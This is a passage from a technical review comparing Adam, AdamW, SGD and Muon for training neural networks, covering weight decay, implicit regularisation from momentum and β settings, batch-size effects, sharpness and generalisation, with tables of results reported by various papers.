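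The optimiser named in each run's label trained only the six convolutional layers. SGD trained the final classification layer and the biases in every run. No run used weight decay, so AdamW and Adam are identical here.

The test losses on CIFAR-10 are almost equal too, at 0.430 for AdamW and 0.429 for SGD. But this run was unlikely to show the runaway confidence described in earlier sections, because Zhang and Lin used label smoothing. This sets the target probability of the correct class to about 0.8 instead of 1. Confidence above that level raises the training loss, so training doesn't push the logits to grow without limit.

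On CIFAR-100, AdamW had the lower test loss, 1.478 against 1.497. This difference is about eight times its standard error, while the 0.13-point difference in accuracy is less than twice its standard error. The two optimisers can therefore produce probabilities of different quality even at equal accuracy, and here AdamW's were slightly better.

With this network, Muon made about a fifth fewer errors than either AdamW or SGD on CIFAR-10 and led both by more than three points on CIFAR-100. The difference between AdamW and SGD was much smaller.

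Yao and colleagues got very different results, with SGD about four points ahead on CIFAR-100 for both the ResNet and the DenseNet. They chose AdamW settings close to common defaults, with a learning rate of 0.001, β1 of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.01. But 0.001 was also the lowest learning rate they tried, and Wilson and colleagues found Adam's best rate on their VGG to be 0.0003. The rate Yao and colleagues chose for SGD, 0.1, was well inside the range they tried. SGD's lead may therefore be smaller under equal tuning.

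The same ResNet and DenseNet, with the same optimiser settings, show almost no difference on CIFAR-10. Accuracy there is closer to its ceiling, but this is only part of the reason, because the relative difference in errors is smaller too. With the ResNet, AdamW made 4% more errors than SGD on CIFAR-10 and 18% more on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, so which solution the optimiser finds may matter more there. But the data alone do not produce the gap, since Zhang and Lin found no difference in accuracy on CIFAR-100. Their experiment used a different network, training length and weight decay, and comparing the two papers cannot show which of these is responsible.

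### Which networks still favour SGD

With good tuning, Adam and SGD show no measurable difference in test error on VGG with CIFAR-10 or on the small network that Zhang and Lin trained. In both cases Adam could match SGD with a tiny ε, so it did not need the large ε that makes it behave like SGD with momentum.

The evidence on ResNets is less settled. Choi and colleagues found that all their optimisers performed about equally well with a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they reached 77.1% validation accuracy with a ResNet-50 and NAdam, a variant of Adam with a different form of momentum. The best published result for SGD with momentum and standard image processing was 76.5%. But the NAdam run used an ε of 9,475, which made the update close to ordinary momentum, so the gain probably came more from careful tuning than from adaptive steps.

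The ResNet-18 results from Ruan and colleagues favour SGD instead. SGD kept its lead over Adam after they tuned the learning rate and schedule for each. It also led when they froze the trained networks and fitted new linear classifiers on top to classify satellite images, food, flowers and cars. These tests measure robustness and transfer, which can differ between networks that are equally accurate on ordinary test images, as the perturbation experiments in the previous section showed. They do not establish that SGD makes fewer errors on clean ImageNet images.

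For other convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, whether Adam or SGD does better again depends on how thoroughly the settings are tuned. When Choi and colleagues tuned only a constant learning rate for one such network, Adam did worse than SGD with momentum, but it did better once they tuned all the settings. Light tuning thus commonly gives SGD a lead of several points on convolutional networks, and present evidence suggests that a careful search removes most or all of it. No comparison here tests the larger ResNets and DenseNets on CIFAR-100 with such a search.

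With transformers, the order reverses and Adam does better than SGD. The vision transformer that Ruan and colleagues trained did better with Adam on damaged images and in the transfer tests. They left SGD out of their language experiments because it does not train such models effectively. Choi and colleagues did test SGD on their transformer for news text. Adam needed 60% as many steps as SGD with momentum to reach the target loss, and a quarter as many as plain SGD to reach the same final result.

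Ruan and colleagues cite two proposed reasons for Adam's advantage on transformers. The first is that the loss curves much more steeply in some parts of a transformer than in others, so a single learning rate suits few of them. The second is that language data contain many rare words, which seldom produce a gradient. Both reasons concern how quickly an optimiser can lower the training loss. Adam's lead on transformers may therefore come largely from reaching a lower training loss, as part of SGD's lead did at the end of the 2017 run.

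## Weight decay in Adam and AdamW

Without some restraint, the weights of a classifier that fits its training data keep growing, and researchers commonly restrain them in one of two ways. An L2 penalty adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the training loss, which adds $\lambda w$ to the gradient. Weight decay leaves the loss alone and shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step. Under plain SGD, the two are the same thing:

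$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,(g_t + \lambda w_t) = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Common deep-learning libraries therefore implemented only the penalty and often called it weight decay, even for Adam. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) showed in *Fixing Weight Decay Regularization in Adam* that the penalty and weight decay differ under Adam, and argued that this difference was a major reason for Adam's extra test errors.

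### Two equal weights with unequal gradients

With an L2 penalty, $\lambda w$ enters Adam's running averages together with the data gradient, so Adam divides both by the same denominator. AdamW keeps the decay out of the averages:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon} - \eta\lambda\, w_t$$

Suppose two weights both equal 1. The first typically has gradients of ±10 from the data, and the second ±0.01. The signs alternate, so these gradients move neither weight on average. The learning rate and λ are both 0.001.

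| | Shrinkage per step, first weight | Shrinkage per step, second weight | Steps to halve each weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, penalty or decay | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 690,000 and 690,000 |
| Adam with L2 penalty | 0.0000001 | 0.0001 | 6.9 million and 6,900 |
| AdamW | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 690,000 and 690,000 |

Adam's penalty barely shrinks the weight with large gradients. Raising λ to 1 would halve that weight in 6,900 steps, but the second weight's penalty gradient would then be a hundred times its data gradient, and that weight would shrink to almost zero within a few thousand steps. Tang and colleagues found a similar sensitivity to λ on CIFAR-10, where Adam's test error rose drastically once λ exceeded about 0.05, while AdamW's showed no such rise at 0.5.

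Loshchilov and Hutter prove that no choice of λ makes Adam with an L2 penalty equivalent to AdamW when the denominators differ between weights. If each weight had a fixed denominator $s_i$, AdamW would be equivalent to Adam with the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i s_i w_i^2$, which penalises weights with large gradients most strongly. Small changes in these weights affect the loss most, so Loshchilov and Hutter suggest that AdamW may reach flatter solutions.

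Adam's denominators change the path of training, but not where the penalised loss has zero gradient. The weakness of L2 in Adam therefore matters in runs too short to converge, and in networks whose loss has many minima, unlike that of a linear model.

### The 2017 experiments on CIFAR-10

Loshchilov and Hutter trained a 26-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs at each point of a grid over the initial learning rate and λ. With an L2 penalty, Adam's best results were about as good as with no penalty (λ = 0) and clearly worse than SGD's. AdamW's best results were substantially better than Adam's and rivalled SGD's. Its best λ also depended much less on the learning rate, which makes tuning easier.

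They then trained a wider version for 1,800 epochs at an initial learning rate of 0.001, with 12 strengths of L2 penalty in Adam and 7 strengths of decay in AdamW. AdamW's test error was 15% lower in relative terms, which would reduce an error of 4% to 3.4%. They found the same relative improvement on a version of ImageNet with images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

For the first half of these runs, the learning curves of Adam and AdamW often coincided. After that, AdamW often had lower training loss as well as lower test error, so some of its gain could have come from better optimisation. Loshchilov and Hutter checked this by plotting test error against training loss for the best settings of each method. At similar training loss, AdamW still had lower test error, which suggests that it generalised better. The comparison covers only test error, so it doesn't show whether AdamW also prevented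 test loss from rising.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) compared weight decay with an L2 penalty for SGD, Adam and K-FAC, an optimiser that uses approximate curvature, in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*. Weight decay did better wherever the two methods differed. One explanation they propose is that smaller weights raise the effective learning rate, because a step of a given size turns a short weight vector further than a long one.

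### How far decay limits confidence

Any decay that keeps the weights bounded also keeps the logits bounded, so the loss on a misclassified test example can no longer grow forever. The height of the limit depends on the method. Take a model with one weight and one training example, whose only feature is 1, and use the loss $e^{-w}$. An L2 penalty stops the growth when $\lambda w = e^{-w}$. AdamW stops it when the decay balances the normalised step:

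$$\lambda w = \frac{e^{-w}}{e^{-w}+\varepsilon}$$

The final weight is the training margin, and it is also approximately the cross-entropy loss on a test example with the feature reversed.

| | Final weight |
|---|---|
| No decay | Grows without limit |
| SGD or Adam, L2 penalty, λ = 0.0005 | 5.8 |
| AdamW, λ = 0.01, ε = 0 | 100 |
| AdamW, λ = 0.01, ε = 10⁻⁸ | 20 |
| AdamW, λ = 0.1 | 10 |

With an L2 penalty, the shrinking loss gradient soon becomes too weak to offset the penalty, even when λ is small. AdamW rescales the gradient step to full size, so the weight grows until it approaches 1/λ or the gradient becomes so small that ε limits the step. If training lasts long enough, AdamW can therefore produce a far more confident network than Adam with a modest L2 penalty.

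Xie and Li (2024) prove a general form of this limit in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*. If full-batch AdamW converges, its final weights satisfy the first-order optimality conditions for

$$\min_w L(w) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_i |w_i| \le \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

These conditions require every weight either to have a zero gradient or to sit at the limit, with the gradient step pushing it outwards. When the loss is convex, the final weights solve the constrained problem exactly. The theorem assumes that ε is zero, β1 is no larger than β2, the learning rate never increases, and the sum of the learning rates over all steps is infinite.

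The idea is easiest to see when Adam's step is the sign of the gradient. AdamW's update is then

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t + \eta\lambda\left(-\frac{\operatorname{sign}(g_t)}{\lambda}\right)$$

The new weights are a weighted average of the old weights and a corner of the cube in which every weight lies between −1/λ and 1/λ, so weights that start inside the cube stay there. The update uses the corner that would lower the loss most if the loss were linear. Frank–Wolfe, an older method for constrained problems, follows the same rule.

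For a linear classifier on separable data, a very small λ makes AdamW's solution approach the direction with the largest ℓ∞ margin, as Adam's does without decay. A small L2 penalty instead leads towards the direction with the largest ℓ2 margin. Decoupling the decay therefore does not turn Adam's solution into SGD's, even when it brings their test errors closer.

In an ordinary run the cube is mostly out of reach. With a constant learning rate of 0.001 and λ of 0.01, 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 at a batch size of 128 take about 78,000 steps. Even a weight that moved in one direction throughout would reach only 54 of the permitted 100. Most weights receive noisy gradients instead. If each step is a random move of size $\eta$, the noise adds $\eta^2$ to a squared weight and decay removes $2\eta\lambda w^2$, so the weight settles near

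$$|w| \approx \sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}}$$

or 0.22 at these settings. This size falls as the learning rate falls, and in layers followed by normalisation, smaller weights produce larger gradients. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) and *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) study a correction that lowers λ in proportion to the learning rate, which keeps $\eta/\lambda$ constant. The first of these papers reports more stable weight and gradient norms than with AdamW.

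### Repeated images and text seen once

Weight decay does more than keep the weights small. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs using SGD with different learning rates. After epoch 250, they lowered the learning rate to 0.001 in every run. Runs with the same weight decay coefficient λ ended with the same training loss and weight norm, but those that started with a large learning rate made fewer test errors. Neither the norm nor the penalised loss can explain that difference.

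Their explanation starts from the size of the gradients. Without decay, the weights grow, the training loss approaches zero and the gradients of individual examples vanish, along with the random differences between batches. Decay holds the weights down, so at a large learning rate the loss levels off above zero and the noise persists. They conjecture that SGD then behaves, on average, as if it were minimising

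$$L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 + \eta\,\sigma^2\,\|J(w)\|^2$$

where σ is the scale of the noise and $J$ measures how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the weights. In tests on Tiny ImageNet, runs with the same product of $\eta$ and λ had similar test errors and a similar $\|J\|$. Raising the product lowered $\|J\|$ throughout, but past a certain point test error rose again, so a smaller $\|J\|$ is not always better. The image experiments used SGD, and they don't establish that the same mechanism explains AdamW's advantage over Adam.

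Language models that see each text about once have little opportunity to overfit. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a GPT-2 with 124 million weights for 50,000 steps and found almost no generalisation gap, even without decay. Weight decay with a λ of 0.1 or 0.3 still lowered the final training loss. They then trained without decay but adjusted the learning rate so that $\eta_t/\|w_t\|$ matched the runs with decay, and this reproduced the whole loss curve. Decay thus worked by changing the effective learning rate. A plain L2 penalty in Adam gave a similar improvement.

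The match required 32-bit arithmetic. The adjusted runs diverged in the less precise bfloat16 format. With longer text passages and a learning rate of 0.001, all three bfloat16 runs without weight decay also diverged, while those with weight decay remained stable.

Much stronger decay helps when text is scarce and models train on it repeatedly. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the best λ was 1.6 for a model with 300 million weights trained for 16 epochs and 3.2 for one with 1.4 billion weights trained for 8 epochs, compared with the usual 0.1. With strong decay, training and validation loss both fell more slowly at first but ended lower. By Xie and Li's formula, a λ of 3.2 limits the size of every weight to about 0.31, compared with 10 at the usual setting, so the limit itself may matter here.

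*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) compares weight decay at λ = 0.1 and λ = 1.0. When models saw the data only once, the stronger decay gave a higher loss at every compute budget. With repeated passes over 250 million distinct tokens, its loss became lower than that of the weaker decay at about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. These results suggest that decay can protect against overfitting once a language model repeats its data many times, although D'Angelo and colleagues conclude that it is seldom useful as an explicit regulariser.

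### Holding the weight norms fixed

A more direct way to stop the growth is to hold the norm of each layer's weights constant. Gupta, Ramanath and colleagues (2021) do this in *Logit Attenuating Weight Normalization*, or LAWN, after a few epochs of normal training. At each later step, the method removes the part of the gradient that points along the weights, takes the optimiser's step and rescales the layer to its fixed norm.

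They argue that large logits inflate the loss on wrong answers and also keep the network from moving away from a poor solution once the training loss is nearly flat. They demonstrated this on a film-recommendation task, where training with Adam had stalled after 115 epochs. Dividing all the scores by five left the rankings unchanged. But when they continued training with the weight norms fixed, the test rankings first got worse and then became better than Adam had achieved.

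The table gives their accuracies at a batch size of 256, with a ResNet-50 variant on ImageNet and a VGG-19 on the CIFAR datasets.

| | SGD | SGD with LAWN | Adam | Adam with LAWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.99% | 93.96% | 93.48% | 93.91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.49% | 73.67% | 70.84% | 72.99% |
| ImageNet | 76.00% | 76.12% | 71.16% | 76.18% |

LAWN brought Adam level with SGD on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and closed about four fifths of the gap on CIFAR-100. It hardly changed SGD's results, which suggests that SGD's ordinary weight decay already had most of the same effect. However, Gupta and colleagues kept Adam's β1, β2 and ε fixed, and *Adam vs. SGD*, which also applies LAWN to image classification, acknowledges that tuning such settings can close the gap but takes more computation. LAWN is meant to reduce errors, and Gupta and colleagues left test loss and calibration to later work.

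### What weight decay does not explain

Adam can match SGD without decoupled weight decay. Choi and colleagues removed the gap between the two on VGG by tuning SGD's momentum and Adam's ε along with the learning rate, and Zhang and Lin found equal accuracy on CIFAR-10 with no weight decay. Switching to AdamW does not guarantee a match either, since it still trailed SGD on CIFAR-100 in the comparison by Yao and colleagues.

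The form of weight decay can also change the solution without changing accuracy. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, using over 3,900 training runs on small image datasets. In neural collapse, the last-layer features of each class shrink towards a single point, and the class averages spread out symmetrically. Networks trained using Adam with an L2 penalty often approached this state, but those trained using AdamW did not.

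One reason is that the cross-entropy gradient sums to zero across the classes. With ten classes, it might be −0.9 for the correct class and 0.1 for each of the others. SGD preserves this balance, and weight decay removes any imbalance left from the starting weights. The signs of the same gradient sum to 8, so sign-like steps keep adding an imbalance, which decoupled decay can limit but not remove. An L2 penalty added to the gradient can eventually reverse some of the signs and correct the imbalance.

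Zhao and colleagues then moved gradually from AdamW to Adam with an L2 penalty, keeping the total λ at 0.0005. The network came closer to neural collapse, but validation accuracy barely changed. This test used MNIST, where almost any reasonable network does well, so it could easily miss a difference that would appear on harder images.

Weight decay also does not explain the effect of batch size. In the image model that Tang and colleagues analysed, AdamW fails with large batches just as Adam does. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026) compared the training loss of SGD and Adam on a vision transformer and a GPT language model, with and without decay. In both cases, the advantage shifted from SGD to Adam as the batch size grew.

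## Momentum, learning rate and batch size: do they lead Adam to sharper solutions?

Momentum, the learning rate and the batch size can change which solution an optimiser reaches, even though they do not appear in the training loss. Many researchers believe that flat solutions generalise better than sharp ones and that Adam's usual settings lead to sharper solutions than SGD's. If both beliefs are right, they help explain why Adam makes more test errors than SGD.

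### The hidden penalty in gradient descent

With a tiny learning rate, gradient descent follows a smooth path called the gradient flow, which runs directly downhill at every point. A larger step leaves this path because the gradient changes along the way while the step keeps its initial direction. Backward error analysis, a technique from numerical mathematics, finds a slightly different loss whose gradient flow passes closer to the actual steps.

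Let $g$ be the gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. Over a time $\eta$, the flow moves the weights by about $-\eta g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}Hg$, while gradient descent moves them by $-\eta g$. The difference is $-\frac{\eta^2}{2}Hg$. Since the gradient of $\|g\|^2$ is $2Hg$, adding $\frac{\eta}{4}\|g\|^2$ to the loss would produce the same difference. Gradient descent therefore approximately follows the flow of

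$$\tilde L(w) = L(w) + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\|\nabla L(w)\|^2$$

For example, take the loss $w^2/2$ and a learning rate of 0.2. One step of gradient descent multiplies $w$ by 0.8. Over the same time, gradient flow multiplies it by 0.819 on the original loss and by 0.803 on the modified loss.

The extra term is related to sharpness, because moving the weights a short distance $r$ in the worst direction raises the loss by about $r\,\|\nabla L\|$. But the gradient is zero at a minimum, so the penalty mostly affects the route training takes and has little influence once the weights are close to a solution.

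### What momentum adds to SGD

Ghosh, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit regularization in Heavy-ball momentum accelerated stochastic gradient descent*, extend this analysis to momentum. After the first few steps, a momentum setting of $\gamma$ gives an effective learning rate of $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. The modified loss becomes

$$\tilde L(w) = L(w) + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\frac{1+\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\|\nabla L(w)\|^2$$

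At the same effective learning rate, momentum makes this penalty $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ times as strong, or 19 times at $\gamma = 0.9$, because its running sum includes gradients from earlier points. Where the gradient is shrinking, these older gradients are larger than the current one, so momentum moves the weights faster towards regions with small gradients.

A model with two weights shows how momentum affects sharpness. Suppose the loss is $\frac12(1-w_1w_2)^2$, so every pair of weights with $w_1w_2 = 1$ is a solution. The sharpness of a solution is $w_1^2+w_2^2$, which is 2 at (1, 1) but about 16 at (4, 0.25). Ghosh and colleagues ran gradient descent on a model of this form from the same starting point with momentum settings of 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, keeping the effective learning rate at 0.01. Each increase in momentum led to a flatter solution, with a smaller $w_1^2+w_2^2$.

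They also trained four types of image network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at an effective learning rate of 0.1, without weight decay or a learning-rate schedule. The highest momentum setting, 0.8, almost always gave the best test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, raising momentum from 0.3 to 0.8 improved a DenseNet from 85.1% to 88.6% and a ResNet-18 from 78.7% to 82.4%. However, the ResNet's standard deviation over seeds and final epochs fell from 9.3 points to 0.4, so its low average at momentum 0.3 may partly reflect accuracy that was still fluctuating.

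Momentum also has effects that could lead to worse solutions. At the same effective learning rate, it reduces the variance of the noise in each step by the same factor of 19, and there is evidence that this noise helps generalisation. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that this is why momentum is usually only slightly better than plain SGD. Momentum also raises the maximum sharpness at which training is stable from $2/\eta$ to $2(1+\gamma)/\eta$, which makes it 19 times as high at equal effective learning rates. If only this limit mattered, momentum should lead to sharper solutions.

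Small batches add another penalty to SGD's modified loss, on the variance of the gradient between batches. Wang, Vaysse and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks*, tested its effect on a network that classifies the nodes of a large graph. They compared updating after every batch with adding up the gradients of all the batches before each update, which removes this penalty. Updating after every batch raised test accuracy from 70.9% to 77.7% with SGD and from 76.8% to 82.6% with momentum, but only from 83.0% to 83.2% with Adam. It also means more updates per epoch, so some of SGD's gain could come from better optimisation.

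### Adam's two averages work against each other

The averaged gradient in the numerator of Adam's step acts like momentum, but the averaged squared gradient in the denominator has the opposite effect. Where gradients are shrinking, the denominator still includes larger past gradients, which slows the weights down. Where gradients are growing, the denominator is too small because it still includes smaller past gradients, which speeds the weights up. The average with the longer memory has the stronger effect, and with the usual settings that is the one in the denominator.

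Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2023), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, derive the size of this effect for full-batch training. When ε is negligible, Adam approximately takes sign-like steps on the modified loss

$$\tilde L(w) = L(w) + \frac{\eta}{2}\left(\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1} - \frac{1+\beta_2}{1-\beta_2}\right)\|\nabla L(w)\|_1$$

where $\|\nabla L\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute gradients. This sum also approximates a kind of sharpness. If every weight may change by at most $r$, the loss can rise by about $r\,\|\nabla L\|_1$.

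The table gives the coefficient of $\|\nabla L\|_1$ at a learning rate of 0.001. A negative coefficient rewards large gradients, and a positive one penalises them.

| β1 | β2 | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.999 | −0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | −0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

At the default settings (first row), Adam is drawn towards steeper regions. The derivation assumes a small correction, but a coefficient of −0.99 is not small, so the formula is probably a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

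The full formula replaces each absolute gradient with $\sqrt{g_i^2+\varepsilon}$ and multiplies the β2 term for weight $i$ by $g_i^2/(g_i^2+\varepsilon)$. When ε is much larger than the squared gradients, Adam behaves like SGD with momentum. The β2 term disappears, and the rest becomes that method's penalty. Cattaneo and colleagues put ε inside the square root, so a value of 10⁻⁸ starts to matter when gradients fall to about 10⁻⁴, much earlier than in standard Adam.

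Cattaneo and colleagues tested the prediction by training a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch Adam for at least two thousand epochs. With β1 fixed at 0.99, raising β2 increased the softened gradient norm and lowered test accuracy. With β2 fixed at 0.999, raising β1 reduced the norm and improved test accuracy. Small convolutional networks and vision transformers behaved similarly. These results support the theory, but they come only from full-batch training with β1 and β2 close enough together to avoid large jumps in the loss. They also acknowledge that the theory does not fully explain why Adam often generalises better than SGD on transformers.

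### With small batches, the effect of β2 reverses

Most networks train on small batches. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, add batch noise to the theory. They approximate Adam as a method without memory plus a correction, then average the correction over all possible orders of the training examples.

For SGD with momentum, the result is a penalty on the squared gradient norm and another on the variance of the gradient noise, so memory and noise both favour flat regions. In Adam, memory favours sharp regions at the usual settings, and noise can offset this. The outcome depends on how the batch size compares with the noise scale

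$$B = \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{\|\nabla L\|^2}$$

where $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the variance of individual examples' gradients, summed over the weights. When the batch size equals $B$, the noise in the batch gradient is about as large as the gradient itself.

With β1 at 0.9, the theory predicts that the effect of raising β2 reverses near a batch size of $2B$. Raising it pushes Adam towards sharper regions when batches are much larger than this, and towards flatter ones when they are much smaller. With β2 at 0.999, the best direction in which to change β1 also reverses, near a batch size of $B$. Cattaneo and Shigida therefore recommend the defaults (β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.999) for small batches and equal values, such as 0.9 for both, for large ones.

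These predictions give only the direction of each effect. The derivation replaces the separate noise level of each weight with one average and drops several terms, and it may be inaccurate for very small batches.

The experiments mostly agree. Cattaneo and Shigida trained a transformer with 55 million weights on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, until it overfitted. With small batches, a higher β2 mostly lowered the best validation perplexity, but this effect gradually reversed as the batches grew. They also used AdamW to train a Llama-3 model with 280 million weights on 25 billion tokens, showing it each text once. The effect of β2 on sharpness and validation loss again reversed between batches of 64 and 1,024 sequences.

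### Tests of β2 on image classifiers

In earlier experiments in *Tuning Adam(W)*, Cattaneo and Shigida trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 images with β1 at 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.001, varying β2 and the batch size. The accuracies below are approximate readings from their plots.

| Batch size | Effect of raising β2 on validation accuracy | Range of accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | Slight improvement | 93.8–94.3% |
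| 4,096 | Improvement, then decline | 93.1–93.6% |
| 16,384 | Improvement, then decline | 91.9–92.6% |
| 50,000 (full batch) | Decline | 88.5–90.5% |

The pattern matches the later theory, but β2 changes accuracy by only about half a point at the two smaller batch sizes. Moving from batches of 1,024 to the full training set lowers accuracy by about four points, even with the best β2.

A small convolutional network trained on full batches gave a less clear result. With β1 at 0.99, validation accuracy fell from 85.5% at a β2 of 0.9 to 83.2% at about 0.998, as the theory predicts. With β1 at its default of 0.9, the training loss repeatedly jumped, and smaller values of β2 gave much lower sharpness but also slightly lower accuracy, within a range of 83.2% to 84%.

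On WikiText-2, Cattaneo and Shigida found that tuning β2 lowered each run's best validation perplexity by between 1% and 13% compared with the default of 0.999. The training loss kept falling towards zero while the validation loss started to rise after about 30 epochs, so a better β2 can improve the best checkpoint without preventing the later rise. Gronich and Vardi showed that changing β2 also changes how fast the training loss can fall, so its effect on test performance need not come from sharpness.

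### Stability and the choice of β1 and β2

Bai and colleagues attributed Adam's loss spikes to a high β2, which makes the denominator slow to react when gradients suddenly grow. If β2 is too low relative to β1, old gradients remain in the numerator after they have faded from the denominator, so the ratio can become very large.

Gould and Tanaka (2024), in *Continuous-Time Analysis of Adaptive Optimization and Normalization*, calculate where this begins by treating training as a continuous process. They define

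$$C = \frac{2\beta_2(1-\beta_1) - \beta_1(1-\beta_2)}{\beta_1\beta_2}$$

and prove that Adam's updates stay below a fixed bound when $C$ is positive. When $C$ is negative, the bound grows exponentially at a rate of $|C|/2$ per step. With β1 at 0.9, the edge of the stable region is at a β2 of about 0.82, so the default settings are well inside it. With β1 at 0.99, the edge is at about 0.98.

They trained a transformer with 30 million weights at 64 pairs of settings along a curve that crosses the edge. The largest updates stayed bounded inside the region and grew at almost exactly the predicted rate outside it. In a second set of runs along the same curve, test loss fell faster for settings further from the edge, but by step 3,000 all settings inside the region had roughly the same test loss.

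The theorem does not guarantee instability outside the region. The small convolutional network in *Tuning Adam(W)* reached its best accuracy with β1 = 0.99 and β2 = 0.9, which is outside the region, and its training curve was smooth.

The learning rate $\eta$ separately limits sharpness. Because Adam rescales each weight's step, the limit applies to the curvature after rescaling. It is $(2+2\beta_1)/((1-\beta_1)\eta)$, or $38/\eta$ when $\beta_1$ is 0.9. In full-batch training with this $\beta_1$, Cattaneo and Shigida found that the rescaled sharpness hovered around the limit. Sharpness before rescaling can be much higher under Adam than under SGD, because Adam takes smaller steps along weights with large gradients.

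### Escaping from sharp basins

An older explanation involves noise in the gradient, which can move the weights out of one basin (a region of the loss surface around a minimum) and into another. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2020) argue in *Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning* that SGD escapes narrow basins sooner than Adam and so more often ends up in wide ones.

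They found that very large values of the gradient noise are far more common than a Gaussian distribution would allow. They model the noise with a distribution whose density falls as $1/|x|^{1+\alpha}$ for large values. A smaller $\alpha$ means more extreme values, and $\alpha = 2$ corresponds to a Gaussian. For small learning rates, their theorem gives an expected escape time of roughly

$$T \approx \frac{\alpha}{2}\cdot\frac{\eta^{-(\alpha-1)}}{M}$$

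where $M$ measures the set of jumps large enough to leave the basin. At a learning rate of 0.001 and with $M$ unchanged, lowering $\alpha$ from 1.8 to 1.2 shortens the expected time by a factor of about 95.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the role of basin width with the function $\min(x^2, a(x-1)^2)$, which has one basin around 0 and another around 1. A larger $a$ makes the second basin narrower but changes its height only a little. For each value of $a$, they ran 1,000 simulations of SGD's noise, each starting at 1 and lasting 2,000 steps.

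| $a$ | Width of the basin | Runs that escaped | Average steps to escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 100% | 122 |
| 500 | 0.09 | 65.6% | 457 |
| 150 | 0.16 | 10.1% | 1,898 |

Simulations of Adam and of SGD with momentum gave similar results, so this test supports the link between width and escape but does not show a difference between the optimisers.

In the theory, Adam and SGD differ for two main reasons. First, Adam's running average smooths out occasional huge gradients, which makes its noise less extreme. SGD with momentum averages gradients too, so this distinguishes Adam only from plain SGD. Second, with or without momentum, SGD's noise is largest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply, which helps it leave a basin. Adam divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, which evens out the noise across the weights and removes most of this advantage.

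The measurements on real networks are less decisive. In fully connected networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, $\alpha$ was similar for SGD and Adam at most steps and much lower for SGD at others. SGD's accuracy, unlike Adam's, dropped suddenly after about 1,000 steps on MNIST and 150 on CIFAR-10, then improved quickly, as if the weights had jumped to a better basin.

The theory also assumes a basin that curves upwards in every direction from a single minimum. On separable data, cross-entropy has no such minimum, and the gradient noise shrinks as the training loss falls. The escape account may therefore apply to an early stage of training, but it explains little of the long stage when training loss is already tiny but test loss is rising.

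Persistent noise can still move the weights from one solution to another within the same basin. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) analyses training with randomly perturbed labels, which keep the gradients noisy even at a minimum. Adam then drifts towards solutions with a smaller sum of the square roots of the individual weights' curvatures. Ghosh and colleagues show that adding random noise to the weights in gradient descent instead penalises the plain sum of the curvatures. If one solution has curvatures of 100 and 0 and another has 25 and 25, the plain sums are 100 and 50, so noisy gradient descent favours the second. The sums of square roots are both 10, so Adam's drift favours neither, although the largest curvature, the usual measure of sharpness, is four times as high in the first.

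### Do flatter solutions generalise better?

In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) tested the link between sharpness and generalisation directly. They compared SGD, Adam and Muon using Airbench, a fast training program for a VGG-like network on CIFAR-10. They tuned each optimiser over at least 128 trials, then trained 64 networks with the best settings. They measured the generalisation gap as training accuracy minus validation accuracy.

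They measured ordinary sharpness (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian) and adaptive sharpness, which is the largest rise in loss when each weight's change is limited in proportion to its size.

| | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Gap, in points | Ordinary sharpness | Adaptive sharpness, in hundredths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, fixed learning rate | 87% | 80% | 7 | 62 | 2.06 |
| Adam, fixed learning rate | 91% | 87% | 4 | 134 | 1.93 |
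| Muon, fixed learning rate | 97% | 90% | 7 | 69 | 0.82 |
| SGD, decaying learning rate | 98% | 92% | 6 | 3 | 0.32 |
| Adam, decaying learning rate | 99% | 92% | 7 | 105 | 0.56 |
| Muon, decaying learning rate | 100% | 94% | 6 | 45 | 0.71 |

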